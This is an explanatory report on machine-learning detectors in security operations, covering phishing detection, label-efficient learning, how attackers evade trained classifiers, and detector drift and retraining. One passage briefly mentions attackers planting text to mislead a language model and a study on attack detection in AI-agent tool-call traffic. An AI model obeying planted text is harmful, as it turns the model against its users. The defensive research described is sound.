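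Sampling is the other weak point, because the analyst judges a whole group by a few of its sequences. In the first month, 238 groups contained more than one risk level, and these held a third of all grouped sequences. Most mixed only neighbouring levels, such as low and medium. But if a group of 1,000 sequences contains five from an attack, a random sample of ten has only about a 5 per cent chance of including any of the five. The analyst would probably mark the group as harmless, and the system would then discard later sequences that match it. DeepCASE also examines each device separately, so it cannot connect an intruder's activity on a laptop with their activity on a server.

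### Ranking attacks without training labels

A SOC can also start from the number of alerts it can check and ask for only that many of the most suspicious events. *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that took this approach at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Vern Paxson co-wrote the paper, and the design follows the advice to keep the scope narrow by looking for one kind of attack, an email written for a particular organisation or person that leads the recipient to a fake login page.

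The laboratory had 370 million emails from almost four years and fewer than ten known attacks of this kind. Even a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would have produced 370,000 false alarms. Flagging unusual sender names would not have helped either, because more than 40 per cent of sender names appeared in exactly one email.

The researchers therefore examined only emails in which somebody had clicked a link, and described each click with four numbers. Two measure how often employees had visited the website before and how many days before the email arrived they had first visited it. The other two describe the sender and depend on the type of deception. If an attacker has taken over a colleague's account, they measure how many times that colleague had previously logged in from the same city and how many employees had ever logged in from there.

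In all four features, the researchers knew which direction was suspicious. An unfamiliar website is a worse sign than a familiar one, whereas a website with an extraordinary number of visits may be rare but is no threat. Their method, Directed Anomaly Scoring, uses this knowledge. If low values are suspicious, then

score(E) = the number of other events E′ for which Eᵢ ≤ E′ᵢ in every feature *i*.

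An example with three emails and only the two login features illustrates the scoring. The first sender has never logged in from the city before, and only one employee ever has. The second is a remote worker with 300 earlier logins from a town where no colleague has logged in, so the employee count is again one. The third has two earlier logins from a city that 500 employees have used. The first email scores 2 because it is at least as suspicious as both others in both features. The other two score 0 because each is less suspicious in at least one feature than any email it is compared with. A standard anomaly detector might flag the remote worker, because that combination of numbers is rare.

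The laboratory's security team set a budget of ten alerts a day. To raise alerts immediately, the system kept the 300 most suspicious clicks of the past month, 30 times the daily budget, and alerted on any new click at least as suspicious as one of them. It raised a median of seven alerts a day. An analyst could check a month's alerts in less than 15 minutes, because they could dismiss 98 per cent of them in about two seconds each from the subject, sender and link alone.

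Directed Anomaly Scoring detected 17 of 19 known attack campaigns, including two successful ones that the laboratory had not discovered. With the same features and the same budget of seven alerts a day, three standard anomaly detectors each found three or four. The best of them would have needed 91 alerts a day to find 17. Directed Anomaly Scoring still had very low precision, producing around 500 alerts for each campaign it found, but the laboratory could tolerate this because each alert was quick to check.

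The recall of 17 out of 19 is less certain than it looks. Staff found 12 of the 19 campaigns by checking alerts from earlier versions of the same detector, which favours the detector in both the recall figure and the comparison. Only seven, all successful attacks, came from the laboratory's own incident records. The system detected six of those, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for recall of roughly 42 to nearly 100 per cent.

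The method also fails when an attack looks harmless in even one feature. The successful attack that it missed used a fake page on Dropbox, a website with an excellent reputation. The network monitor could not record visits to encrypted websites, which is a much bigger limitation now that most of the web uses encryption. The features also need enough past records. With one month of records instead of six, the median rose to 18 alerts a day and the system missed another attack.

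### Which alert should an analyst label next?

Laboratory staff labelled 15,521 alerts during the study, but Directed Anomaly Scoring does not learn from such labels. In active learning, by contrast, the model selects the next examples for a person to label, then retrains with the new labels.

Suppose a model gives four alerts these probabilities of being attacks: 0.97, 0.91, 0.55 and 0.48. An analyst has time for two. Showing the top-ranked alerts would uncover 1.88 attacks on average, if the probabilities are right. Uncertainty sampling would instead choose the two closest to 0.5 and uncover only 1.03, but the analyst's answers would be more informative. The information expected from a verdict, in bits, is

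H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Labelling the top two alerts provides about 0.6 bits of information in total, while labelling the two uncertain ones provides about 2.0. The uncertain alerts are therefore usually better for training, but reviewing the top two is better for today's security. A SOC can hardly leave an alert unexamined when it has a 97 per cent probability of being an attack, so showing analysts the top-ranked cases is the more natural choice. AI2, the system of Veeramachaneni and colleagues, does this.

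If the model gives an attack a probability of 0.03, neither strategy would show it to the analyst. Only a random check of low-scoring events, or a report from elsewhere, would reveal the mistake. Uncertainty sampling selects alerts that confuse the model because their labels should be the most informative, but security analysts may also disagree on these alerts, so the labels can be the least reliable. Before the model has seen any attacks, its probabilities mean little, so a team usually has to begin with anomaly scores or rules.

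### Pre-training on unlabelled logs

Many recent methods are designed to learn more from each label. In self-supervised pre-training, a model first learns from unlabelled logs by filling in hidden parts. It can learn, for example, that a hidden word before a script's web address in a command is probably the name of a download tool. Researchers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a few labelled attacks. *Traffic-MoE* (2026) applies the same two stages to network traffic, with a model that predicts the next piece of a connection.

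Bae and colleagues pre-trained their model on 7.3 terabytes of computer audit logs, which they turned into graphs of programs and files linked by actions such as "read" and "execute". They argue that a few attack examples can help detect many attacks because attackers reuse methods. In MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, 85 per cent are recorded as used by two or more known groups. Their argument depends on organisations sharing logs or models from attacks they have suffered, which confidentiality often prevents.

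The researchers tested the model on 25 simulated campaigns. They never trained it on attacks by the team that staged the test attacks, so it could not succeed by recognising that team's habits. Pre-training improved accuracy by 16 per cent. In the first campaign, the model found all nine parts of the graph that contained attack activity, while two models trained only on benign data found eight and five. It wrongly flagged 55 of the 225 benign parts, compared with 91 and 161 for the other two models.

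The model beat the benign-only models in the first campaign but wasn't good enough to use by itself. The 225 benign parts came from only 20 minutes of logs, so 55 false alarms would be far too many for a SOC. The model also missed two other campaigns completely.

Other results disagree about how much pre-training helps. *NetVAD* (2026), which combines a pre-trained traffic model with an anomaly detector trained without attack examples, reports that pre-training was essential to separating attacks from normal traffic. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) found almost no benefit. It measured the chance that a randomly chosen attack would score higher than a randomly chosen benign session, where guessing would give 50 per cent. On one dataset, with 1 per cent of the labels, pre-training raised this figure from 50.8 to 53.0 per cent. With 5 per cent or more,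 an ordinary supervised model did as well or better.

Those data record the actions of AI agents, so the result may not apply to network traffic or audit logs. The two studies also used different training methods. Still, a team that has a few hundred labels should try a simple supervised model first, because pre-training takes extra work and may not improve the results.

### Inventing the missing attacks

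Researchers can also generate attack examples. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Network Intrusion Detection using Augmented Negative Pairs* (2025) uses altered copies of benign traffic as stand-ins for attacks and trains a model to separate them from the originals. On a corrected version of CICIDS2017, this worked better than earlier anomaly detectors and self-supervised methods. The method assumes that real attacks differ from normal traffic in roughly the way the altered copies do, but the traffic of an intruder using a stolen password may not differ in that way.

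More ambitious methods generate entire attacks. *Knowledge-to-Data* (2026) uses language models to produce labelled network traffic from written descriptions, without a test network. Realistic traffic is hard to generate. According to the survey *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), synthetic traffic has to obey network protocols, keep events in a plausible order and fit the layout of the network, and adding it to the training data does not always improve detection. For example, if synthetic traffic shows a server replying before anyone has contacted it, a detector can learn to recognise this mistake instead of the attack.

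Labels can also cause problems. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), the researchers had to repeat the test because the dataset they gave the language model already contained the correct answers. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) avoids inconsistent labels by using a conventional simulator to generate each employee's actions and record which are malicious. A language model writes only the text of messages. The labels are correct by construction, but they cover only attacks that the simulator's designers thought of. To find out whether such data help, a team has to train one detector with them and one without, then compare the two on real attacks that were not used to train either.

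## How do attackers get past a detector that was trained on past attacks?

A supervised detector learns which features went with past attacks, and attackers control many of those features. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), Sven Krasser, chief scientist at the security company CrowdStrike, said that malware detection models use features such as a file's size, its icon, the names of its functions and whether it has a digital signature. A malware author can replace an icon in minutes without changing what the program does.

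At the same workshop, Alex Kantchelian, a software engineer at Google, compared supervised detection to automatically tuned rules. Attackers can sidestep these rules as they do handwritten ones. Evasion means altering an attack so that a trained detector does not flag it.

### Account takeover in two stages

Some attacks change partway through. Veeramachaneni and colleagues describe how criminals take over customer accounts. The criminals first test many username and password pairs on a website, using a small number of IP addresses and buying little or nothing. Later, they or other criminals log in with the working passwords and spend money using the payment cards linked to the accounts. At this stage, they generally use a separate IP address for each account to avoid raising suspicion.

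Suppose an online shop sees the following pattern:

| Activity | Accounts per address | Purchases per account |
|---|---:|---:|
| Testing stolen passwords | 400 | 0 |
| Spending with stolen accounts | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary customer | 1 | 1 |

If the shop has labelled only the password testing, its detector may learn to flag any address that tries more than 20 accounts. When the criminals come back with 40 working accounts and 40 addresses, each address tries only one account, and the detector misses them all. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because ordinary customers also try one account per address.

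Other features, such as the time between login and checkout, could still reveal the theft. But a detector trained only on password testing is unlikely to learn to use checkout times, since criminals rarely reach checkout in the first stage. The shop would do better to act while the first stage is visible, by resetting the password of every account that logged in successfully from a flagged address.

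### Drift and adaptation

Data also change when nobody is trying to avoid detection, which is ordinary concept drift. If the accountant's company opens an office in Singapore, logins from there become normal, and a detector trained before the move will raise false alarms. If an intruder finds that the company blocks logins from Singapore and connects through an address in Bellevue instead, the intruder is adapting. Unlike the office opening, this change would not have happened without the detector.

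Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that methods built for drift don't fully deal with adaptation, because these methods let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier. A team that retrains its model on last month's attacks may keep up with drift, but attackers can adapt to each new model.

Deliberate evasion is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in attacks. When a detector misses a new phishing page, analysts can't tell from the logs whether criminals redesigned the page to get past it or just chose another brand to imitate. A detector can also alter its own future training data without any action by attackers. Phil Venables of Goldman Sachs told the National Academies workshop that such feedback can gradually narrow the range of behaviour that a team examines.

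### The cheapest change that works

Dalvi and colleagues described evasion as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Let *x* be an event, *y* its true class (attack or benign), *A(x)* the event after the attacker has altered it, and *C* the classifier's verdict. The attacker can alter only attacks and chooses *A* to maximise the average of

U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)),

where U_A is what the verdict is worth to the attacker and *W* is the cost of the alteration. The defender chooses *C* to maximise the average of

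U_C(C(A(x)), y) − the cost of measuring the features.

To get a single attack past the detector, the attacker looks for the changes that bring its score below the threshold with the smallest loss, and makes them only if the gain exceeds that loss. The loss includes any harm to the attack itself. For example, a spammer won't rewrite an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

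For example, the shop's new detector gives a purchase points for each of two features. The points for a feature are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share of fraudulent purchases that have it to the share of ordinary purchases that have it. The detector flags any purchase that totals more than 2 points.

| Feature | Fraudulent purchases | Ordinary purchases | Points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
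| Address used by many accounts | 60% | 1% | +4.1 |
| Address used by few accounts | 40% | 99% | −0.9 |
| Purchase within a minute of login | 50% | 5% | +2.3 |
| Later purchase | 50% | 95% | −0.6 |

A thief scores 6.4 if they use one address for many accounts and buy immediately. Each successful purchase is worth $20. A fresh address costs $2, and waiting costs $1 on average because the account's owner may notice the break-in.

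| Change | Cost | Score | Flagged? | Profit |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| None | $0 | 6.4 | Yes | $0 |
| Wait before buying | $1 | 3.5 | Yes | −$1 |
| Use a fresh address | $2 | 1.4 | No | $18 |
| Do both | $3 | −1.5 | No | $17 |

The thief therefore changes the address but still buys immediately. If a purchase were worth only $1.50, no disguise would be worth its cost. The shop only has to make evasion cost more than the theft is worth.

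A defender who expects this can recalculate the points. For each kind of event, the defender adds up the probabilities of all the attacks that a thief would turn into it:

P_after(x′ | attack) = sum of P(x | attack) over every x for which A(x) = x′.

If the two features are independent, 20 per cent of thefts were already quick purchases from little-used addresses. Another 30 per cent were quick purchases from busy addresses, and these thieves have now switched to little-used ones. Quick purchases from little-used addresses now make up 50 per cent of thefts, compared with about 5 per cent of ordinary purchases. This gives them a score of 2.3, so the shop flags them.

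The original detector caught 60 per cent of thefts before thieves adapted and none afterwards. The recalculated detector catches 50 per cent, but it flags about 5 per cent of ordinary purchases instead of 1 per cent. Thieves can then respond by waiting as well.

Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 harmless words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while a filter designed to account for such changes missed 93. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the other missed 164.

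In the word-adding test, the anticipating filter also raised no false alarms, instead of two. It worked on the assumption that spam would no longer arrive unaltered, so it let through legitimate emails that resembled unaltered spam.

These results are a best case for the defender, because both sides knew each other's costs and the simulated spammer used exactly the strategy the filter was designed to counter. When Dalvi and colleagues let the word-adding game continue for many rounds, it never settled. Words that spammers added became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them. Once the words had disappeared from spam, they looked harmless again, and spammers went back to using them. A team that removes an old rule because attackers have stopped using the trick it catches may see the trick return.

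### From numbers to a working attack

The shop example assumes that the attacker can set features directly. This is unrealistic for most security data, because a detector calculates its features from a real program, connection or login. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between the feature space, which contains the numbers, and the problem space, which contains the real objects. An attacker may know which numbers would get past the detector and still be unable to build an attack that produces them.

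They list four constraints on a change in the problem space:

- **Available transformations:** the attacker must be able to make the change. It may be possible to add code to a program, for example, but not to remove any.
- **Preserved semantics:** the altered attack must still do its job.
- **Plausibility:** it must look ordinary to a person who examines it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the change must survive any cleaning that the system does before the model receives the data, such as removing unused code.

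Meeting these constraints usually changes other features too. If **x** is the original list of features and **δ** is the change the attacker wants, the result is **x** + **δ** + **η**, where **η** contains the side effects. For example, an intruder might try to hide a large download by imitating a busy day in the accountant's office. The intruder then has to open more files and send more emails, but the emails go to real people, who may reply and ask about them. Side effects can raise or lower the score, and the attacker often can't calculate them in advance.

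Network traffic has similar constraints. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that traffic features are highly correlated. For instance, adding packets to a connection also adds bytes and may make the connection last longer.

But the constraints don't prevent evasion. Pierazzi and colleagues used software to add pieces of code from harmless apps to Android malware. They tested the altered apps on a well-known malware classifier and on a version hardened against evasion. Every app the software produced got past both classifiers, typically after a few minutes of computation. This result excludes apps on which the software crashed, and the researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything about the classifier.

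Hardening forced attackers to change more features, but it also made the classifier miss far more unaltered malware. Before any evasion, the original classifier detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test (90 per cent), while the hardened version detected 4,108 (69 per cent).

The added code never ran, so the apps behaved as before. The attack was designed to defeat only detectors that, like both classifiers, examine an app's code without running it. A detector that monitored the apps as they ran would have had the same malicious behaviour to detect.

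### Looking like an employee

An intruder who logs in with a stolen account, as most of NCSA's did, may not need malware. Kantchelian told the workshop that someone who takes over an employee's machine can inherit all of the employee's legitimate access. Access controls that are working correctly will then let the intruder in.

Intruders can also use the administration tools already installed on a network, which IT staff use every day to run commands on other machines, copy files and create accounts. A detector trained to recognise malicious files then has none to examine, and the record of an intruder's command may be identical to that of an administrator's. Only the circumstances differ, such as who ran the command, from which machine and what happened next.

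A detector that flagged every use of these tools would mostly flag harmless activity. Krasser also warned against underestimating how many harmless programs look malicious just because their design is unusual.

### What do real attackers do?

Much of the research on evasion uses gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in each feature would move the detector's score, so an attacker can use it to choose the most useful changes. Calculating it exactly requires access to the model's internals. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents for attackers who had used gradients and found none.

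They then examined data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 phishing samples, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks known for decades. They attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted.

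This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses advanced ones. The sample contained only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would have excluded any page that an attacker had optimised so well that the detector classified it as harmless with high confidence. The researchers wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

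*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical when the model keeps changing. *A No-Defense Defense* similarly argues that an outsider cannot see a network detector's gradients or freely send it test inputs, and that simple, blind alterations are more practical. Both papers cite Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of real cases, so they are not independent observations of what attackers do.

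Attackers may not need gradients to get similar results. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which tests optimised attacks on a detector in actual use, models an attacker who runs much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. This takes more attempts, so success depends heavily on how many the attacker can make.

Krasser calculated that an attacker who makes 500 attempts against a detector that catches 99 per cent of malware has a 99.3 per cent chance of getting through at least once:

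1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but variants of one program tend to resemble each other, so a detector that recognises one may recognise them all. About 495 of the attempts would also raise an alert. Those alerts matter a great deal to an intruder inside a monitored network, but little to a criminal testing malware on a private copy of a security product.

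Attackers have to consider time as well as the number of attempts. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on optimisation. A criminal in a hurry might prefer the third-placed team's approach. However, of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that the researchers reviewed, only three gave any cost in dollars.

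Real attackers also face a whole system rather than a single model. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, a spammer on Facebook has to get past several layers of detection. The early layers block high-volume attacks, including attempts to probe the system with repeated queries. The final verdict comes after a delay, which makes it harder for spammers to learn which change worked.

Attackers can also use cloaking, which shows the phishing page to the victim but something harmless to the security scanner, so even a perfect model would have nothing malicious to detect. For *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied ten months of phishing messages that had passed every security layer at five companies, and had to design their analysis software to overcome cloaking. Because recipients had recognised and reported all of these messages, the study provides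 little evidence about those that fooled everyone.

Attackers can also corrupt a model's training data (poisoning), flood analysts with alerts, or plant text that misleads a language model. Ndichu and colleagues note that some analysts respond to constant false alarms with blanket suppression rules, which leave blind spots that skilled attackers can exploit. They also list resistance to deliberate evasion as one of the persistent gaps in research on alert screening.

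A phishing page that gets past a detector still has to fool a person. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while others were easy to spot. Most of the pages the detector's vendor supplied were poorly made. A security team with limited time should therefore first work on catching the pages that fool both the detector and people.

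### Cheaper variation

The July 2022 phishing data predate the widespread use of chatbots, so they cannot show how attackers behave now that language models can rewrite messages and code for them. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a comment that engineering a tool to produce many different attacks with no obvious mark in common takes more effort than the optimisation behind an evasive attack. Language models can do some of that engineering.

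In the shop example, a disguise cost $2, so a thief had no reason to disguise a purchase worth $1.50. If the cost fell to 10 cents, disguising it would be profitable. The game therefore suggests that cheaper disguises would make evasion more common even without new methods, because many small attacks would become worth disguising. Detectors that rely on wording, file contents or page design should be affected most, since a language model can vary all of these cheaply but can't as easily give a criminal control of a bank's email domain.

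### Features that are expensive to change

Detectors last longer if they use features that an attacker cannot change without spending a lot or giving up the purpose of the attack.

| What the detector uses | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|
| A list of known malicious web addresses | Use a new address |
| Words common in past spam | Add or replace words |
| Many accounts on one IP address | Obtain more addresses |
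| A famous brand's design in an email from someone else | Weaken the imitation, or take over one of the brand's own accounts |
| Access to documents that don't fit the employee's job | Leave the documents alone, or steal a more suitable account |

Dave Baggett, the founder of the email security company INKY, described the fourth approach at the National Academies workshop. A brand forgery has to look like an email from a company such as Microsoft to fool the victim. INKY's software identifies the brand from the email's text and design, then checks whether the message really came from that company. It also looks for disguised spellings, such as "rn" in place of "m". An attacker who makes the forgery more convincing also makes it easier for the software to match to the brand.

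Email phishing has kept working, as the messages that Boulila and colleagues collected show, although Baggett hoped in 2019 that it might stop working over the next three to five years. Some phishing imitates a person instead of a brand, and a message from a hijacked account comes from the account owner's real address.

Google's system for protecting internal documents, which Kantchelian presented, uses the last feature in the table. It learns which employees normally open which documents. It represents each document by the employees who have opened it before, and each employee by information such as job title, department and past activity. The team used pairs of employees and documents from the logs as examples of normal access, and randomly paired employees with documents they had never opened as examples of suspicious access. The model therefore needed no record of past attacks and was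 not limited to methods that earlier attackers had used.

An intruder who has taken over a receptionist's account can imitate the receptionist's working hours, but can't steal the designs for an unreleased product without opening them. According to Kantchelian, the system caught the early steps of a simulated attack by Google's own testers, and also caught employees who were looking for documents to use in a competing business. He reported very low false positive rates over two years, but the workshop record contains no figures.

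The system would miss an attacker who stole the account of one of the product's engineers, because that engineer would be expected to open the designs. It also raised false alarms about employees who were moving to a new role and had started opening documents that did not match their old role.

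## How fast does a detector go out of date, and can retraining keep up?

New attacks and harmless changes, such as software updates, can make a trained detector less accurate. Researchers measure how quickly this happens by training a detector on older data and testing it on each later period without updating it. Most of these tests use malware, because public collections contain years of dated samples, whereas few SOCs can share even one year of labelled alerts. Ndichu and colleagues recommend the same kind of test for alert screening, but found little evidence that screening systems stay effective in working SOCs.

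### Why random splits inflate results

Researchers have often used random splits instead, shuffling the data, training on most of it and testing on the rest. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so related samples end up in both the training and test sets, as with the alerts from NCSA's Postgres attack. The detector can then recognise families in the test that would have been new to it in real use.

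Published scores of up to 0.99 made Android malware detection look like a solved problem until Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, re-examined it with 129,000 apps. They proposed three rules for a fair test:

- Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
- Malicious and benign samples must come from the same period. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by functions that Android did not offer when the malware was written.
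- The test must contain a realistic share of malware, which for Android is about 10 per cent.

The share of malicious apps matters because a higher share raises precision even if the detector has not improved. A detector with a recall of 50 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent has a precision of 85 per cent when a tenth of the apps are malicious and 98 per cent when half are.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on 259,230 apps for an extended version of *TESSERACT*. They trained two detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from every month from 2015 to 2018. The detectors were Drebin, a simple linear model, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. The scores are F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

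| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random split | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Both detectors lost most of their accuracy within two to three years, and the neural network stayed accurate no longer than the simple model. Each yearly figure is the average of the monthly scores, with the first and last months given half weight.

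Other kinds of malware seem to change more slowly. A detector for Windows programs, trained on three months of 2017, averaged 0.80 over the next 21 months. Much of its loss came at the start of 2018, where the dataset's makers had deliberately added malware that was harder to detect. A detector for malicious PDF files averaged 0.97, but that test lasted only ten weeks.

Even with samples in date order, a test can overstate a detector's performance if it uses labels that did not exist at the time. Antivirus products often miss a new malicious program and recognise it weeks later. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) studied 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. They retrained their detector every week, and when they used only labels that existed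 at the time, it caught 72 per cent of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. With labels collected months later, it appeared to catch 91 per cent.

That was only about one percentage point less than with a random split, so the labels caused nearly all of the inflation in this experiment. Most Android tests also train on antivirus verdicts that had time to mature, so even their time-ordered results may be too favourable.

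### Ten years without an update

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing. These are the results for LightGBM, a common method based on decision trees:

| Test period | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
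| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.97 |
| 2016–2017 | 51% | 1.9% | 0.59 |
| 2018–2025 | 64% | 1.3% | 0.47 |

Over time, the detector missed far more malware but also raised fewer false alarms. A SOC using it would have had a shorter alert queue and no obvious sign of the missed malware, because analysts examine only what the detector flags.

About 37 per cent of the apps in this collection are malicious, so precision and F1 would be lower with a realistic share. The percentage of malware missed does not depend on that share, so it is the more useful figure here.

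An overlapping team, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), got similar results with a newer collection of apps in *McNdroid*. They trained only on apps from 2013. With features taken from the app's files, LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.92 on apps from 2014 to 0.36 on those from 2018–2025. Adding records of what the app did when it ran and which of its functions called one another raised the 2018–2025 score to 0.48. But this combined version had scored only 0.40 on apps from 2016 and 2017, so a team can't tell from a model's age alone how much accuracy it has lost.

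### What sets off a drift alarm?

A team rarely has enough fresh labels to measure how many attacks it misses, so it may watch the data for changes instead. A drift detector compares recent data with the training data and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold.

A common measure of drift is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For every value of a feature, it compares the share of old records at or below that value with the share of new ones, and takes the largest gap. For a yes-or-no feature, this is the difference between the old and new shares of records with a "yes". If 20 per cent of the training apps ask to read text messages and 34 per cent of new apps do, the statistic is 0.14. Kamol and colleagues found an average of 0.14 in 2025 for the features that describe how an app's functions call one another, compared with almost zero in 2013.

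Such a change need not involve attacks. The joint probability of an event's features *x* and its true class *y* has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, call a change in P(x) virtual drift and a change in P(y | x) real drift. Suppose the accountant's company changes its VPN provider. Staff logins now come from new addresses, so P(x) changes without any attack. If intruders later start using the same provider, a login from one of its addresses becomes more likely to be malicious, so P(y | x) changes even though the logins as a whole look much as they did before.

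In the apps Kamol and colleagues studied, benign software changed more than malware, probably because Android and developers' habits had changed. Such virtual drift can cause false alarms, so it may be a good reason to retrain, but it doesn't show that attackers have adapted.

Missing a real change in attacks is more dangerous than a false alarm about one. At NCSA, true attacks caused about 0.01 per cent of alerts. If every attack changed completely while everything else stayed the same, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for any feature of the alerts could rise by at most 0.0001. No practical alarm would detect that among ordinary daily changes.

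Some methods therefore score each event separately. CADE, a method from 2021, groups the training samples and measures how far a new sample lies from the nearest group, relative to that group's usual spread. A sample beyond a chosen distance goes to an analyst. This catches the detector's mistakes only if they lie far from the known groups.

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested whether uncertainty scores could identify detectors' mistakes, using Android apps from 2022 to 2024 and 16 combinations of detectors and scores. The 400 most uncertain apps each month included between 17 and 31 per cent of a detector's mistakes, compared with about 12 per cent for a random 400. With CADE, mistakes were concentrated among apps close to the known groups, which had low drift scores.

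The researchers also tried to keep the workload constant. Each month, they set the alarm threshold to a level that would have sent analysts an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. That should have been about 12 per cent of new apps, but the actual share ranged from 9 to 24 per cent, depending on the method. An analyst team's workload could therefore double without any increase in attacks.

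### Retraining on a fixed number of labels

Miller and colleagues tested how much a few expert reviews could help. Their system labelled a program malicious if antivirus products had detected it or if the current model gave it a very high score. It sent the highest-scoring of the remaining programs to a reviewer and treated the rest as benign.

Ten reviews a day raised detection from 72 to 77 per cent, and 80 a day raised it to 89 per cent, all at a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. On average, the first ten daily reviews added about half a percentage point each, and the next 70 less than a fifth of a point each.

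The researchers simulated the experts by revealing antivirus verdicts from at least eight months later. When the simulated reviewers recognised only 90 per cent of malware and mislabelled 5 per cent of benign programs as malware, detection with 80 reviews fell to 82 per cent.

The 80 daily reviews also covered an unusually large share of the data, roughly one in 15 of the 1,200 or so programs the system received each day. Those programs were only about 1 per cent of what VirusTotal received, and the researchers warn that a larger stream may need more reviews. Kuppa and Le-Khac estimate that labelling about 100 samples of web data would take eight hours. At that speed, 80 reviews would take most of an analyst's day.

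Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, worked with smaller labelling budgets. Without updates, their Android detector's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months. They trained a neural network to place members of the same malware family very close together, different malware families fairly close, and benign apps far from all malware. When the model's verdict on an app conflicts with the labels of its neighbours, an analyst judges whether the app is malicious and names its family. The model then continues training with the new labels.

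| Labels per month | Malware missed, mid-2013 to 2018 | Malware missed, mid-2020 to 2021 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 15.2% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 13.7% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 9.4% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 7.8% | 21.5% |

On the older apps, a detector without updates missed an average of 38 per cent of malicious apps, while the best earlier method, given 200 labels a month, missed 14 per cent. On the newer apps, raising the budget from 50 to 200 labels a month brought no improvement. Chen and colleagues used simulated analysts, who always answered correctly and immediately.

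In later tests, these gains depended heavily on the data. Kamol and colleagues ran the method with 400 labels a month and got an F1 of 0.96 on apps from 2014, 0.87 for 2016–2017 and 0.71 for 2018–2025. These scores are much higher than their detectors' scores without updates, but retraining did not stop the decline.

Herzog and colleagues got worse results. They trained ten detectors on 67,953 labelled apps from 2021 and gave each 400 new labels a month. From July 2022 to December 2024, the best average F1 was 0.435, and an adapted version of Chen and colleagues' method scored 0.39. Every detector lost between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points a month. The number of new apps fell from about 5,600 to 1,700 a month during the test, so by the end the researchers were labelling almost a quarter of them. Accuracy was still falling even then.

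On the two older collections that Chen and colleagues used, the best scores with the same budget were 0.85 and 0.93, and nearly every detector stayed level or improved. How each group defined malware may explain part of the difference. For their 2019–2021 collection, Chen and colleagues counted an app as malware only if more than 15 antivirus products flagged it, while Herzog and colleagues required two. The lower threshold includes more of the doubtful cases that a deployed detector has to handle.

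More labels would help, but with diminishing returns. Kan and colleagues found that labelling 1 per cent of new apps, about 42 a month, raised DeepDrebin's average F1 over four years from 0.49 to 0.65. Labelling a quarter of new apps raised it to 0.79, and labelling all of the more than 200,000 apps raised it only to 0.82. Even a detector trained on every past label can face new kinds of malware the next month.

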